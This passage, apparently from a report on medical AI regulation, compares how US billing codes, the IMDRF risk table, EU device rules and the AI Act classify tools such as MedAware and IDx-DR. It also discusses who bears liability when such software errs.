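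"Autonomous" has an unusually wide meaning here. The AI Clinician, displaying its recommendations on a screen, would probably be autonomous at Level I because it recommends a specific dose, but on most other scales it is only advisory. IDx-DR would also be at Level I, since a person still has to arrange the referral. If the clinic's computer automatically booked an appointment with an eye specialist unless a physician cancelled it, the service would move to Level II or III, even if the software analyzed the image in the same way.

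Billing for eye screening depends on whether software or a person reads the image. Code 92229 covers retinal imaging with an autonomous analysis and report at the point of care. Codes 92227 and 92228 cover imaging that clinical staff or a physician reviews remotely.

MedAware probably counts as augmentative if it turns the patient's record into a measure of how unusual an order is. The AMA wants evidence that a novel measure affects how doctors manage patients, and the Israeli ward study provides some, because doctors changed later orders after many of the alerts. But nobody is likely to bill for each prescription that software checks in the background, so the category may never matter for this product.

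These categories are a poor guide to safety because they do not depend on how ill the patient is, and a manufacturer could move a product from augmentative to autonomous by adding a recommendation to a score. Manufacturers may have a financial incentive to take or avoid that step. HLC's *A changing paradigm of procedure coding for software-based services*, written before the May meeting, described a proposal for a separate coding framework for algorithmic analysis, which could change the incentives again.

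### How serious the condition is

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, published a risk table in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The table categorizes software by how serious the patient's condition is and how the software's information is used. Category IV has the highest potential impact on patients.

| What the information is for | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
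|---|---|---|---|
| Treating or diagnosing the patient | IV | III | II |
| Driving clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informing clinical management | II | I | I |

Information that "drives" management guides the next test or treatment. Information that "informs" it triggers no immediate or near-term action.

MedAware supports the safe use of medicines, which counts as driving management. Software used across several conditions takes the category of the most serious one, so if MedAware checks prescriptions for critically ill patients, it belongs in category III. IDx-DR detects a disease that can cause irreversible loss of sight if treated too late. If the disease counts as serious, IDx-DR is also in category III. A stricter reader could call the disease critical, because blindness is a long-term disability, and choose category IV. The advisory MedAware and the autonomous IDx-DR can therefore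 fall in the same category.

The IMDRF's own examples show how much the category depends on the choice of row. Software that plays sounds to relieve tinnitus, a ringing in the ears, is in category III because it treats the patient. Software that calculates an insulin dose is in category II because it only aids treatment. A wrong insulin dose can kill, so it is hard to defend putting this software in the lower category.

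The IMDRF also based its insulin example on the view that such treatment is not normally time-critical. The FDA describes an almost identical insulin calculator, with the same function and users, but concludes that it does support time-critical decisions.

The forum's later document, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), does not replace the table or sort products into classes. It recommends describing software by 15 features, including the patients, users, setting, inputs, timing and role in the workflow. Autonomy is one of the 15, with four degrees:

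- Autonomous: the output affects the next clinical step without a user's intervention.
- Conditionally autonomous: this happens only for some results, as when software reports normal findings and sends abnormal ones to a clinician.
- Supervised: the output takes effect without approval, but a user watches and can stop it.
- Non-autonomous: a user considers the output when making a decision.

IDx-DR is autonomous on this list, ChestLink is conditionally autonomous, and MedAware looks non-autonomous. MedAware's placement is less certain because of an IMDRF example in which software searches health records for people with prediabetes and shows a clinician everyone above a threshold. The IMDRF calls this software conditionally autonomous and notes that the clinician will not be informed about patients below the threshold.

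When MedAware does not flag an order, the effect is similar, because the doctor may believe the order is fine. But the doctor who wrote the order has at least thought about it, whereas it is possible that nobody has considered prediabetes in a patient the software did not flag.

The forum also recommends that manufacturers assume the software will fail (a probability of 1) and then estimate the risk from other factors. For MedAware, that means estimating how many dangerous orders a pharmacist would catch if no alert appeared, and for IDx-DR, what would happen to a patient with eye disease who is told that her result is negative. The answers depend on the hospital or clinic as well as on the software.

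The FDA refers manufacturers to the 2014 table for risk categories, but its use of international documents is changing. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026. Three weeks later, the revised decision support guidance still listed the withdrawn document among existing policies.

### European device classes and human oversight

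In the European Union, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation sets the class of most medical software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if they could lead to death or an irreversible deterioration. The rule covers both information used by a doctor and information that takes effect without one, so autonomy does not directly set the class.

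Europe has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a clinician can review. In the 2017 Snitem case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a function of prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even though it does not act on the body. MedAware's checks closely fit that description.

A literal reading of Rule 11 could put MedAware in class III, because a wrong dose can kill. EU guidance is more lenient. It maps category IV in the IMDRF's 2014 table to class III, category III to class IIb, and the rest to class IIa. Under this guidance, MedAware and IDx-DR would both be in class IIb. A notified body, a private organization designated by the authorities, must assess products in class IIa and above before they go on sale.

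The class also matters under the EU's AI Act, which treats AI software that is itself a medical device as high-risk if it needs this outside assessment. Rule 11 therefore indirectly determines whether the Act's stricter duties apply. The Act relies on the "intended purpose", which includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so the article uses both ways of describing a system.

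The article does not require a doctor to read every retinal photograph. A clinic could meet much of the duty by letting staff reject a result, refer patients with symptoms whatever the software reports, and stop using the system if audits find a problem. Making staff aware of automation bias may not help much by itself, since even very experienced radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment described earlier.

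These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay covers the chapter that contains Article 14, but not the Act's other obligations. The Medical Device Regulation still applies in the meantime.

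The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists users or improves efficiency. Being a safety component is one way AI becomes high-risk, so the change could help the maker of an AI feature inside a larger device. It would not help the maker of MedAware or IDx-DR if the whole program is a medical device. The Commission can also limit the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection. A European Commission *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend both the device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws.

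| Rule | What mainly decides the outcome | MedAware | IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Type of data, user, time to review the advice | Possibly exempt when it checks new orders | Not exempt, because it analyses an image |
| AMA billing categories | What the software produces and who acts on it | Probably augmentative | Autonomous, Level I |
| IMDRF risk table, 2014 | Seriousness of the condition and use of the information | Category III | Category III or IV |
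| EU Rule 11, with guidance | Harm that a wrong decision could cause | Probably class IIb | Class IIb or III |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Whether the device needs outside assessment | High-risk | High-risk |

In practice, the rules differ most between the United States and Europe. A company might be able to sell a prescription checker in the United States without FDA review but need an outside assessment to sell it in Germany. The eye-screening system needs approval from a regulator or notified body in both places.

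### Who answers for an error

Courts have to decide who pays when a patient is harmed, and none of these categories settles that. Bitterman and colleagues would hold clinicians liable for errors made with assistive software and developers liable for those of autonomous software. Since 2019, AMA policy has been that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and should accept it, for example by carrying insurance.

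This approach is appealing because it assigns liability to whoever has control. A primary care doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph cannot catch IDx-DR's mistakes, while its developer can improve the software and spread the cost of claims over many tests. A doctor who gets a MedAware alert, however, knows the patient and can check the order.

The proposal needs a narrower definition of "autonomous" than the AMA uses for billing. The AMA's category includes Level I, at which a physician must still accept or reject the recommendation. If the billing category decided liability, the developer would pay even when a physician had reviewed a bad recommendation and accepted it. Richard Frank, who co-chaired the group that drafted the categories, said autonomous devices would remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician", according to the AMA's *CPT codes offer language to report AI-enabled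 health services*. His description makes it harder to argue that the physician has handed over responsibility.

The level of autonomy is also too little information to assign blame. Suppose three patients lose some of their sight after IDx-DR tests:

- The software misses the disease in an eligible patient with good photographs. Under the proposal, the developer is liable.
- A clinic tests a patient who already has blurred vision, although she needed a specialist whatever the result. The clinic has the weaker case.
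- The software detects the disease, but nobody arranges the referral. The software made no error.

The software is equally autonomous in all three cases. A court would need to know which patients it was intended for and who was responsible for the next step.

Even when a patient is eligible for screening, one missed diagnosis does not prove that the software was defective, because every screening test misses some disease. Courts do not hold doctors liable for every missed diagnosis, only for care below a reasonable standard. If developers were liable for every miss, they would be held to a stricter standard than the ophthalmologists whose workload the software is meant to reduce.

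The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured patient must prove a defect, the damage and a link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive does not distinguish between levels of autonomy, so the maker of an advisory program can be liable too.

### Blame without control

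The most serious objection to holding clinicians liable for assisted decisions is that some may oversee the system in name only. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers.

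The American exemption for decision support could let a software maker blame a clinician for missing an error that the clinician had no time to catch. Software is exempt from device regulation partly because its maker intends it to let a clinician review the basis of its advice. After an injury, the maker can cite that intention to argue that the clinician should have caught the error. But the exemption depends on what the software is meant to make possible, and a hospital can install it where nobody has time for the review.

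Suppose, for illustration, that a proper check takes two minutes and a doctor gets 60 alerts in a shift. Checking them all would take two hours. If she has only 20 minutes, she can check ten, and a lawyer can later ask why she overlooked one of the other 50. If alerts were as rare as MedAware's on the Israeli ward, she would probably have time to read every one. Her legal role is the same in both hospitals, but she has real control only where she has time to check the alerts.

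There is a good argument for keeping some liability with clinicians. A doctor who could never be liable might stop checking, and a developer cannot prevent her from ignoring a clear warning. Utah has promised not to discipline physicians who only lend their names to Doctronic's renewals. This relieves them of one unfair burden but also gives them less reason to look closely.

It would be fairer to divide liability according to whether the overseer had the time, information, skill and authority to change the outcome. Article 26 of the AI Act will move the law slightly in this direction by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that assigns one radiologist to approve 100 reports an hour would then have trouble blaming her alone, because it chose the pace. But the Act does not give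 injured patients a right to compensation, so national courts would still have to decide how much the hospital, the radiologist and the manufacturer should each pay.
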